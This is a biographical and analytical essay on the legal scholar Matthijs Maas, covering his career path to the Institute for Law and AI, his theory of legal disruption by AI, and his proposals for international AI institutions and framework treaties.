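# Matthijs Maas: career and main works, from Copenhagen to the Institute for Law and AI

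## Education, posts and affiliations

Matthijs Maas is a scholar of international law who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, institutions, standards and norms that shape how people build and use AI. He is a Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), an independent think tank with hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England. He wrote *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025). He has argued that AI changes the law itself, that global institutions for AI have to suit a fragmented and changing world, and that states can hold back dangerous technology and bind their AI agents to treaties.

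AI governance barely existed as a field when Maas started his career. A handful of small institutes did much to build it in the 2010s, largely with people trained in other fields, and he worked in or alongside several of them. He came to law late, after studying nuclear weapons, and still uses nuclear cases in his work.

### From nuclear accidents to AI

According to his University of Copenhagen staff profile, Maas took a BA in liberal arts and sciences, cum laude, at University College Utrecht, and then an MSc in International Relations, with distinction, at the University of Edinburgh.

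Maas gave the fullest account of what came next in an interview from about 2021, on the *Matthijs Maas* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. He began by cautioning that he had followed no overarching plan, that he was often just reading the next interesting thing, and that any story he told afterwards would leave out much of the luck. CSER was his employer, and he described its researchers favourably, but the names, places and years he gave fit the other records.

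Around 2013, as a student in Edinburgh, he read *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan's study of near-misses in the nuclear forces of the Cold War. Sagan built on the idea of the normal accident, which the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in the 1980s. A normal accident is one that a complex, tightly connected system will eventually produce, although training and care can make such accidents rarer. They are called normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. Parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene, and each new safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest.

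A low accident rate is good enough for most machines, but it may not be for nuclear weapons. Maas was struck that only luck had prevented an accidental escalation in several of Sagan's cases. He later applied the argument to AI, publishing on how prone military AI systems are to normal accidents. In the CSER interview, he added that he thought the machine learning systems of the time might already be enough to cause a global catastrophe if someone connected them unsafely to nuclear command and control.

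After Edinburgh he worked as an assistant strategic analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch security think tank. In 2014, the year of the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, he was at a think tank working on nuclear questions when he attended a workshop in Amsterdam given by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. In their conversations, Ó hÉigeartaigh described nuclear weapons as one of many extreme risks. Maas did not change careers immediately. He spent the next few years as a diplomatic trainee at the Dutch embassy in Beirut, as an analyst of digital technology at the consultancy NewForesight, and at the coding school Le Wagon, a period described as "itinerant" in his University of Copenhagen profile.

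He stayed close to the subject through work on the side. He did research assistance for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank where he became a Junior Associate, and talked with people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He was also an early member of a research network on the global politics of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

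While working on the Oxford group's research agenda, Maas began to see AI as a general-purpose technology that could also contribute to extreme risks. He doubted that societies would handle it well. He told CSER that they had at best stumbled past catastrophe with nuclear weapons and had stayed on a catastrophic course with fossil fuels.

### A doctorate in law

In 2016 CSER selected Maas to give a student talk at its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, on possible lessons from nuclear nonproliferation for AI arms control. There he met Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar from Copenhagen, and their conversations led him to start a PhD on AI governance under Liu's supervision. He became a PhD Fellow at the Centre for International Law, Conflict and Crisis in the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law, and joined its research group on AI and legal disruption. By his own account, the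 faculty let him explore a wider range of concepts, including ideas about how a technology affects the law meant to regulate it.

The University of Copenhagen lists Maas's dissertation under an earlier title, "Towards a Global Governance Regime for Artificial Intelligence", and describes it as a set of papers. He submitted it in September 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change: Foundations, Facets, Frameworks*. It studies how to govern a changing technology with legal systems that the technology may also change.

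He defended it over Zoom on 21 April 2021, as the university newspaper announced in Uniavisen's *Online PhD defence*. Mikael Rask Madsen of Copenhagen chaired the committee, with Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Lyria Bennett Moses of the University of New South Wales. (The notice gives Maas an LL.M., a master's degree in law, as well as his MSc. His staff profile has only the MSc, and the LL.M. is probably a slip.)

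Two years after submitting his thesis, Maas put it online with a short forum post, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*. He thought most of the analysis had held up "very well, fairly well, or functionally well", but wrote that he would refine a number of the conclusions. He was about to turn the thesis into a book, so he asked readers to tell him which claims had aged badly.

### Cambridge

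Maas joined CSER as a Research Associate in October 2020, a month after handing in his thesis and half a year before defending it, and worked in its AI group, AI-FAR. According to a later version of CSER's *Matthijs Maas* profile, he studied how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, how AI affects international law, and when states, alone or together, have held back from technologies they could have pursued. He also led a submission to the British government on its National Resilience Strategy.

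During this period, Maas explored what he called "Plan-B global governance for AI". He asked what else would be worth doing if states could not agree on a comprehensive regime for high-risk AI in the coming decades. He also asked how, if they did agree on a treaty or an institution, to stop it from weakening or keep new AI techniques from bypassing it.

Maas told CSER that he worked on such risks partly out of hope, because a long future leaves time to correct old mistakes. He also described a worry, comparing existential risks to an exam in which humanity sits several pass/fail papers at once and fails overall if it fails any one of them. Doing well on pandemics would not make up for failing on AI.

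### The Legal Priorities Project and LawAI

Maas had ties to his current employer, the Institute for Law and AI, before it hired him, when it was called the Legal Priorities Project. In July 2022 he published the introduction to *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, a planned series on fifteen rival views of what people worried about advanced AI should do. He thanked CSER and the Project for their support, particularly the Project's 2021 Summer Research Fellowship.

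When a reader pressed Maas to say which of the fifteen views he held, he answered that he was uncertain and preferred a portfolio. He added that his background in governance and international law probably biased him towards regulation, and against plans that rely on engineering alone or on one actor going first.

Maas got his job at the Legal Priorities Project in 2022. The Project reported that it had advertised one visiting and three permanent senior posts early that year and received 79 applications, ten of them from full or associate professors. It made only one offer, to Maas, because it found that very few senior legal researchers already knew the literature on existential risk. This suggests how small the field was and helps explain why his experience at GCRI, Oxford and CSER counted for so much.

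He moved to the Project in the first seven months of 2022. No source gives his first day, but the dates are inferred from CSER's news item *Oxford University Press to Publish ‘Architectures of Artificial Intelligence Governance’* (5 August 2022), which already describes him as a Senior Research Fellow at the Project and only an affiliate of CSER. He later also held the title of Head of AI Research.

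Accounts of when the Project began differ by a year or two. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the institute to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The EA Forum's entry *Institute for Law and AI* gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school two years earlier. The founding dates are easy to reconcile, since the Project dated its inception to late 2019 and announced itself publicly on the forum in August 2020.

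The founders first wanted to find out where legal research could do the most good, and they looked at pandemics, institutional design and the rights of future generations as well as AI. LawAI now says it narrowed its focus to AI because its staff became convinced that AI was the most important legal problem of the time and saw that rigorous legal research on it was scarce.

In May 2023, while the shift was under way, the Legal Priorities Project gave a longer and less flattering list of reasons for it. Its researchers had come to expect transformative AI sooner. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawyers and officials take the subject seriously, and specialists had begun to agree on some useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. The Project also expected diminishing returns from further work on future generations. Legal academics and policymakers had also become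 less receptive to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been prominent donors to effective altruism.

That last reason is missing from the institute's current account of its origins, though it was probably significant. By July 2022, the Project had received nearly $1.2 million from the FTX-funded Future Fund and less than $400,000 from the other two funders listed, according to the edit history of EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry. The old label had become a liability, but this doesn't show that the turn to AI was insincere. The Project had started shifting in 2022, and its stated reasons about AI were good.

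The Project took its new name in the winter of 2023–24. On 28 November 2023 Maas, who posts on the forum as MMMaas, announced three new reports there and linked to the Project's old web address. On 7 February 2024 the organisation advertised its summer fellowship on the forum as LawAI. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), one of the three reports, already has the new name in its citation line, but the institute may well have reissued the file after the change, so the bylines are better evidence of the date.

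Maas joined a team equivalent to about six full-time staff that spent about $1.1 million in 2022. By the end of 2025, the institute had 28 staff and annual expenses of $5.1 million, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### Affiliations and advisory roles

Since starting his doctorate, Maas has had three employers, counting the Legal Priorities Project and LawAI as one. Biographies tend to list his jobs and honorary affiliations together, which can make it look as if he had worked at half a dozen universities, so the table lists them separately.

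| Period | Study or employment | Affiliations and advisory roles |
|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | MSc student, University of Edinburgh | |
| 2014 and the years after | The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies; Dutch embassy in Beirut; NewForesight; Le Wagon | Junior Associate, GCRI; Oxford research network on the politics of AI |
| After 2016, to 2020 | PhD Fellow, University of Copenhagen | Research Affiliate, GovAI |
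| October 2020 to 2022 | Research Associate, CSER | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and King's College, both Cambridge; McLaughlin College, York University; a comparative law centre in Copenhagen |
| 2022 to winter 2023–24 | Senior Research Fellow, Legal Priorities Project | CSER; King's College |
| Since winter 2023–24 | Senior Research Fellow, LawAI | Leverhulme Centre; advisory roles for a UN body and a Dutch-backed commission |

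Maas's lasting affiliation is with the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute that studies the long-term effects of AI. LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas* page lists him as an associate fellow there, while Lawfare's *Matthijs Maas* page lists him as a "research affiliate".

An earlier biography, LawAI's *Dr Matthijs Maas*, lists him among the experts in a consultative network that advised the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel the Secretary-General appointed in 2023. He was not a member of the panel itself. The same sentence in the biography also mentions the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, and could be misread to mean that he was a commissioner.

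The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) lists Maas as a "GC REAIM Expert"; he was not a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and HCSS, where Maas had worked a decade earlier, ran its secretariat, according to the centre. The commission closed in September 2025 with its final report, *Responsible by Design*, in which the chair and commissioners take sole responsibility for the recommendations and thank the expert group for its contributions.

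### The present post

Maas's recent work at LawAI appears under Legal Frontiers, the team that develops legal ideas for problems its members expect more capable AI to bring. In December 2025 he and Tobi Olasunkanmi published a paper on AI agents that follow treaties. In May 2026 the institute issued the proceedings of its 2025 workshop on law-following AI, which are listed among his publications. Maas told LawAI that, for him, the institute "combines the best virtues of the academic and policy worlds."

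The Oxford book took longer than planned. Maas had signed the contract by August 2022 and was to deliver the manuscript a year later, while the Project expected him to spend only 5 to 10 per cent of his time on it in 2023. The book came out in September 2025. He announced it on his newsletter, criticalmaas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, and mentioned in a footnote that Cambridge University Press had given him a contract for his next book that October.

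## The Copenhagen work: how AI changes the law itself

Legal writing on AI usually starts from a case that existing rules fit badly, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, where it is unclear who is liable. At Copenhagen, Maas and his colleagues argued that AI also changes how governments make and enforce law, and how far people and states respect it. They called this legal disruption, meaning the effect of a new technology on law as a system, beyond the separate problems it raises in each field.

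Hin-Yan Liu, Maas's supervisor, coordinated their research group, Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption (AI-LeD). In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Liu, Maas and four co-authors from outside the group developed the idea into a two-stage model. Of these four, John Danaher taught at Galway, Luisa Scarcella and Michaela Lexer were doctoral students of tax and labour law at Graz, and Léonard Van Rompaey worked at both a Copenhagen law firm and the university.

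### The case against one application at a time

Liu and colleagues object to "whack-a-mole" regulation, in which lawmakers write a new rule for each new use of AI. Their running example is the deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording made with AI. Deepfakes appeared in 2017. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and California and China introduced their own bans a few months later.

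The authors thought these laws were an important step but badly aimed, because publicity had set the priorities. Cruder edits already fooled people, and fake text might be more useful to a propagandist than fake video. Technical fixes also became outdated quickly. Early detectors looked for faces that didn't blink or had badly drawn teeth, but new techniques corrected both flaws within months. The worst harm may come without any fake, because once people know that any recording could be forged, a politician caught on a genuine tape can dismiss it. Banning particular fakes doesn't remove this advantage, known as the liar's dividend.

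Weapons and cars that nobody fully controls both raise the question of who is responsible for them, but lawyers treat weapons under the laws of war and cars under the traffic code, and what they learn in one field rarely reaches the other. AI also doesn't fit neatly into the category of agent or object, a distinction on which much of the law depends.

This is a good argument for lawyers in different fields to talk to each other, but a weaker one against narrow laws, since a ban on sexual deepfakes can protect victims even if no one knows how to address political distrust.

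### From a new capability to a legal response

The model starts with affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for the actions that an environment makes possible. A new technology creates affordances, but three obstacles can keep people from using them. The technology may not exist yet. It may exist, but no one has noticed what it allows. Or people may know what it allows but hold back because they think the use is wrong or dangerous.

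These obstacles can disappear years apart, so a technology can disrupt the law long after it is invented. Liu and colleagues cite as an example a 2019 proposal to connect AI to the command of American nuclear forces. People had already recognised this use, and the remaining obstacle was reluctance to adopt it.

A "disruptive moment" comes when officials or lawyers see the new behaviour, or the prospect of it, as a problem that existing rules can't handle. This is a high threshold, and changes that existing rules clearly cover don't meet it. In an example borrowed from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, later one of Maas's thesis examiners, traffic rules plainly apply to cars with electric windows, and nobody asks a court to confirm it. The state can also cause the disruption itself, as when police adopt facial recognition to enforce the criminal law and its side effects then unsettle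 that law.

Three kinds of response can follow. In legal development, legislators and judges patch the law. In legal displacement, technology takes over some of what law used to do. In legal destruction, attempts to regulate keep failing, or the conditions that support the rule of law decay. The table lists the forms of each, with examples from the paper.

| Response | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
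| Development | New gap | AI that tracks a rival's nuclear submarines, outside any existing treaty |
| Development | Uncertainty | An autonomous system that courts could class as agent or object |
| Development | Wrong scope | A loophole in American company law that may let an AI system control a company |
| Development | Obsolescence | A right to work in a society with too few jobs |
| Displacement | Automation | Cameras and facial recognition that identify and punish traffic offenders |
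| Displacement | Replacement | A digital environment that hides the unwanted choice, with no rule to obey or break |
| Destruction | Erosion | Cyberweapons, which governments see as a problem but fail to regulate |
| Destruction | Decline | Printed patterns that let people evade automated surveillance |

One technology can produce all three responses at once. Drones require new rules on liability and no-fly zones, help the police watch people, and help gangs smuggle drugs.

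Deepfakes also illustrate these categories. People had long wanted to forge convincing video, and after 2017 they could. A further affordance is the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real footage as fake, which requires no better software, only a public that knows fakes exist. If a privacy statute doesn't cover fabricated recordings, legislators can widen its scope, which is a form of legal development. For courts and human rights investigators, authenticating evidence may become so expensive that the old rules are no longer worth enforcing, which is a form of obsolescence. Displacement would follow if platforms removed suspect clips automatically before any judge saw them, much as YouTube already does with suspected copyright violations. If narrow bans on deepfakes fail and nothing better replaces them, the result is erosion. Liu and colleagues also suggest that propagandists could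 use fakes to contest a government's authority over what happened, which belongs under decline. They call that category speculative and add that new technology has more often strengthened states than weakened them.

The responses also affect each other. A failed patch can set off another disruptive moment. Lawyers can also repair a doctrine while the decisions that matter move to a software company, which the authors compare to winning the legal battle and losing the regulatory war.

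### "International Law Does Not Compute"

Maas had introduced the three outcomes a year earlier in his own article, *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), which applied them to international law. He wrote that technology changes a legal situation directly, by creating new things or enabling new conduct, and indirectly, by shifting what states want or value. He reached a different conclusion about each outcome.

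Maas thought legal development was possible in principle. He argued this most clearly in the 2020 paper, reasoning that lawmakers can redefine their categories and so should be able to deal with almost any problem they can put into words. If a machine is neither agent nor object, they can create a third category. Some treaties already leave room for additions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, has separate protocols for different weapons and could add one on autonomous weapons.

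Maas expected AI to help enforce compliance, but he thought an "automated international law" unlikely. The domestic examples of displacement suggest one reason. A speed camera works because the state controls the road, the vehicle register and the fine. Nobody has that kind of control over states, which would have to consent to automated enforcement and keep consenting after it penalised them.

His third and bleakest conclusion was that AI would in practice be destructive to key areas of international law, for technical and political reasons. The gaps in the law would be hard to fill, and AI would offer powerful states strategic capabilities that weakened their reasons to join treaties or comply with them. For example, a government that expects AI to find its rival's submarines has little reason to sign a treaty that bans searching for them.

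Cyberweapons are the nearest precedent. Governments and scholars had recognised the danger and called for rules, but attackers are hard to identify and compliance is hard to monitor, and no arms control treaty followed. AI may be even harder to regulate because, as the legal scholar Matthew Scherer has argued, scattered teams can develop it from separately made parts with little visible infrastructure. Maas nevertheless wrote only of "some risk of obsolescence" for distinct regimes, and did not predict the end of international law.

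Maas later gave displacement more attention. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021) examined three routes to it: automating rule-making and dispute settlement, automating monitoring and enforcement, and replacing rules with technical control of behaviour. It listed ten roles that AI might play in the international legal order. As a "patch" or a "cure", AI would help hold scattered treaties together, while as an "asymmetric weapon" it could help erode the order. The 2019 article had acknowledged that AI might help with enforcement, but the 2021 paper gives this possibility much more weight, and his eventual proposal for AI agents that obey treaties goes further still.

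### Does AI need a general theory?

Many lawyers would say that AI doesn't change the law itself. Their argument goes back to 1996, when the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of "cyberlaw" as a subject. He pointed out that courts decide many cases about horses, but nobody learns much from a course on the law of the horse. He thought students should learn general rules, such as those of property and contract, and apply them to horses or the internet as needed. On that view, AI cases belong in existing fields of law.

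Lawrence Lessig replied that lawyers could learn something general about the limits of law from cyberspace. Behaviour depends on social norms, markets and architecture as well as law, and online the architecture is code. A programmer who makes copying impossible has regulated it without a statute. Liu and colleagues built their account of displacement on this idea.

The argument resumed over "robolaw" in 2015. Ryan Calo proposed that lawyers identify the essential qualities of robots, and he named three: they have bodies, they behave in ways their programmers didn't dictate, and people react to them socially. Jack Balkin answered that such lists quickly go out of date. In 1991 a scholar might have thought anonymity essential to the internet, but by 1999 the worry was surveillance. He wanted lawyers to look at what a technology makes newly important in social life.

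Liu and colleagues mostly agree with Balkin, and add an example from the scholar Rebecca Crootof. Early treaties on naval warfare required warships to rescue survivors. The drafters assumed that warships sailed on the surface and had room on board, but navies later began to use submarines. Liu and colleagues also criticize Balkin. They think he underestimates how often technology creates problems rather than merely revealing them, and they fault him for offering no way to rank what he finds.

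In reply to the sceptics, they concede that courts and legislatures often absorb a shock through small adjustments, and they don't want AI law to become a subject of its own. They want lawyers to use AI to examine the rest of the law, and to watch for indirect effects that a specialist in one field would miss.

They also acknowledge that the model has no timeline, doesn't explain why one response follows and not another, and gives little help in recognising a disruptive moment as it happens. They leave open how each response changes social behaviour and values in turn. These are serious gaps. If a technology can lead to development, displacement and destruction at once, and the model doesn't show which will dominate, almost any outcome is consistent with it, which makes it more useful as a checklist than as a theory.

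Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes well beyond Maas, arguing that AI is making law "selectively redundant" and that faith in regulating it through law is misplaced. The Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) sees much less disruption. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book, he holds that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. Legislators will have to amend some rules, but not overhaul regulation. Maritime law, for example, long defined a ship as a manned vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended. Chesterman thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and safety. He makes exceptions for AI that escapes human control and for systems whose actions nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state.

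Chesterman credits Maas with not overstating disruption, so their positions are closer than the older quarrels suggest. The remaining disagreement between the general approach and the field-by-field one is partly factual. If legislators and courts keep settling AI problems with small amendments that last, the general model adds little. It would be more useful if the same failure kept recurring in unrelated fields, or if fixes in one field kept causing problems in another. Erosion needs a separate test of whether rules that most governments say they want go unmade or unenforced, and whether AI is the reason.

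That last condition is hard to meet. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons, despite widespread fears that such weapons would become normal. He attributes this apparent erosion to sympathy for a country under attack, which has nothing to do with AI. Both sides have argued from examples rather than a systematic record. On those examples, the field-by-field view is persuasive within states, where a legislature can amend a statute, but Maas's pessimism is more persuasive between states, where the governments that would have to agree to close a gap in the law may be the ones that benefit from it.

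### Undramatic catastrophes

Liu and Maas made a related argument about catastrophe with Kristian Lauta, another Copenhagen legal scholar, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018). They objected that research on human extinction concentrated on sudden, spectacular causes such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine. They thought slower, duller causes might be more likely, because a society with failing institutions could succumb to something that a healthier one would survive.

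"Governing Boring Apocalypses" borrows a formula from disaster studies that multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure to get risk. The hazard is the outside threat, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. Because the terms are multiplied, halving a vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. The formula is only schematic, since there is no unit for measuring things like institutional decay, but lawyers and policymakers can use it to look for ways to reduce the risk of extinction without waiting for engineers.

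The paper also considers effects of AI other than a possible superintelligence. Advanced surveillance could catch someone engineering a pandemic, but the same tools could help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or expose hidden nuclear forces and so weaken deterrence. Job losses and propaganda could also leave people too distrustful to cooperate on other threats. In a follow-up, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used the Covid-19 pandemic to test and refine the approach, and to examine why international law and institutions had fallen short.

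### The dissertation's question

Maas's dissertation combined this work with his interest in global institutions. In his 2022 forum post, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, he described the dissertation's question as how to govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with governance systems that may themselves change. By then he was using the term "governance disruption", which is broader than "legal disruption" because it also covers the political standing of the rules. The dissertation was less gloomy than the 2019 article. It treated AI as a possible aid to cooperation, since states could use it to support treaties as well as to contest them.

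Maas thought most of the analysis had held up, especially the claims about AI governance. He also thought the manuscript's frameworks for designing institutions remained relevant and underexplored, and said people had used it to explain the stakes of advanced AI to academics new to the field. He didn't say which conclusions he would now refine, so it is unclear from the post whether he still expected AI to erode international law.

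## Global institutions for AI: from the centralisation debate to the 2025 book

Maas's work on legal disruption left open what institutions governments should build if they decide to manage AI together. He worked on this question from about 2019, mostly with co-authors. He expects many overlapping institutions to govern AI for the foreseeable future. He offers no single blueprint, but he wants states to design these institutions so that they can work together and change as the technology does.

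### One organisation or many?

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the next year, and negotiations moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy states. Meanwhile, Maas joined Peter Cihon of GovAI, Luke Kemp of CSER and four others in urging a UN panel to support centralised agencies for AI. A year later, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp tested that advice against earlier attempts at international cooperation.

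Maas and his co-authors used "centralisation" to mean the extent to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The degree of centralisation varies by field. The World Trade Organization handles most of trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. AI institutions had almost no record to study, so the authors examined the benefits and drawbacks of central bodies in other fields. They did not specify what an AI body would cover. It might be only dangerous uses such as cyberwarfare, or only computing hardware.

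A central body has more power than several separate ones. Once the WTO existed, its rule of equal treatment became the basis of world trade, and negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental governance has no central body, and its separate agreements have worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States took nearly three decades to correct this. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, which helps small states and charities that cannot send people to every meeting.

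On the other hand, central institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get a 38 per cent cut from 125 parties. Both rounds took place under the same trade agreement, so they are better evidence that large negotiations are slow than that central institutions are. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly it can discredit better proposals that come later. Cihon and colleagues admit that fragmentation also favours powerful actors in lobbying, since only they can afford to send representatives everywhere.

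Treaties also involve a trade-off between how many states join and how much the treaty requires of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States did join but later left.

The authors took neither side on forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever institution suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners used the same tactic to get landmines banned, leaving a stalled forum and starting a new one. The authors also doubted that anyone could yet tell whether separate AI bodies would learn to coordinate by themselves. Trade agreements did eventually merge into the WTO, but this took decades.

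Cihon and colleagues concluded that an adaptable central body with a manageable mandate would be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Before deciding whether to centralise, they advised, governments should watch whether existing institutions have conflicting rules, take steps to work together and fill gaps that nobody covers. Surveys of officials and computer analysis of the institutions' documents could help with this. Cihon and colleagues chose their historical cases as illustrations rather than sampling them systematically, so the paper is useful for identifying trade-offs but cannot show how large they are.

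### Agreement without shared reasons

Institutions also need advocates, but around 2020 AI policy researchers seemed to be splitting into two camps. One worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, the other about what far more capable systems might do later. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the camps cooperate through what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure and leave their disagreement about principles for later. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

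Maas and Charlotte Stix, who was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, thought both camps could support rules on disinformation or military AI. They acknowledged that such an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the camps may agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which hides their differences without producing any policy. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements tied to specific measures.

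### Seven models and a treaty in two steps

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General supported the idea, and other proposals followed. That year, Maas and the international lawyer José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the proposals in LawAI's *International AI Institutions* and sorted them into seven models by what the new body would do. In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), Maas gave precedents and AI proposals for each model.

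| Function | Precedent | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Build political consensus and set norms | Conferences of the UN climate convention | World AI Organisation |
| Coordinate policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | International AI Organization |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
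| Stabilise and respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| Carry out joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
| Distribute benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Most of these precedents fit AI badly in some respect. Inspectors would have trouble safeguarding AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material, and would need very intrusive powers to try. A joint laboratory might leak its models or speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. An emergency body acts only after something has gone wrong. Maas therefore recommended combining features of several precedents. As one possible result, he sketched a binding treaty that states would negotiate at a special UN conference over two to five years, with majority voting and a board that could vote to update the treaty's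 technical categories.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas considered a framework convention as the form for an AI treaty. States would first agree on aims, general duties and a regular conference, and then negotiate detailed protocols. They could start before they agree on everything, and before anyone knows enough about AI to write detailed rules.

The second step can take more than a decade. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. For the ozone treaties, the gap between convention and protocol was four months. Villalobos and Maas wanted a hybrid, with detailed obligations from the start where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The convention would list protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could offer market access or a share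 of AI's benefits to states that complied.

Maas and Villalobos hoped the convention would produce a unitary regime rather than a fragmented one, which is hard to reconcile with Maas's acceptance of fragmentation elsewhere. They feared that the United States and its allies would sign a treaty on safety, and that China would lead the countries left out of it into a different treaty. The two positions are partly compatible. Cihon and colleagues had already suggested that a modular central body, able to add parts over time, might be desirable, and a framework convention could be one. But the more issues and states the convention covers, the more it faces the trade-off between membership and ambition that Cihon and colleagues described.

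### The book's three lenses

*Architectures of Global AI Governance* grew out of Maas's dissertation and has more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes. Oxford University Press offers it as a free download. According to LawAI's summary of the book, Maas argues that people can still choose how to govern AI, but that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to three kinds of change, each of which he examines through its own "lens".

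The first is sociotechnical change, which is when a technology makes possible a change in what people can do or how they relate to one another. Maas thinks regulation should address this change rather than the technology itself. He had argued for this in an earlier chapter, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, which he offered as a complement to studying AI by application or legal field.

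*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains that the book divides AI into four layers: computational techniques, capabilities, applications and impacts. Techniques are the algorithms and methods that give a system its capabilities, which can supplement or replace human work. People use these capabilities in applications, which have impacts on behaviour, relationships and power. With deepfakes, the technique is a neural network that learns to generate images, and the capability is imitating a particular face. The applications include film-making and fraud, and one impact is that people stop trusting recordings. A law defined by the technique will not cover a new technique with the same capability.

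According to Chesterman, this is roughly why Maas is sceptical of banning techniques and proposes focusing on capabilities for advanced AI. Deciding when to regulate is harder. Regulators can shape a technology early on, when they don't yet know what it will do, but by the time they know, companies and users depend on it and resist change. Maas takes this dilemma from David Collingridge, who described it in 1980, and uses the lens to decide which changes deserve attention first.

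He also sorts the problems that justify intervention into six kinds: ethical challenges, security threats, safety risks, structural changes, common benefits and disruption of governance. The list is meant to help regulators choose a remedy. If a driverless car misreads a road sign, better testing may be enough. If a fraudster clones someone's voice, the regulator faces an opponent who will adapt to its tests. If automation weakens workers' bargaining power, the harm may occur even though every system works as intended and nobody breaks the law.

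The second lens is governance disruption, which extends the Copenhagen argument that AI can force law to develop, displace it or help destroy it. For example, AI may change what courts accept as evidence and how they attribute intent. States or others may also use AI to undermine law by exploiting the weaknesses of international institutions.

A footnote by Maas on criticalmaas shows how quickly a precise rule can become outdated, even without any such attack. In 1991, the United States treated a computer as a supercomputer for export purposes if it reached 195 MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second. By 2001, officials had revised the threshold six times and it stood at 85,000 MTOPS, about 436 times higher, which amounts to a doubling roughly every fourteen months. Had they kept the 1991 figure, they would have been restricting machines far less powerful than those they considered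 sensitive in 2001. The figures don't separate the effect of faster chips from that of commercial or political pressure.

A numerical limit can work if someone has the authority to keep changing it. One government made six revisions in a decade, but the parties to a treaty might not manage even one, which is a good reason to include something like the board in Maas's 2024 sketch. Some proposed AI treaties would cap the computing power used to train or run a model. The right cap could also fall, because better training methods can achieve the same capability with less computation.

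Vague rules have their own problems. Chesterman gives the example of the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. Rayón-Viña thinks that perhaps the most problematic part of this lens is the balance between rules too specific to last and rules too general to apply.

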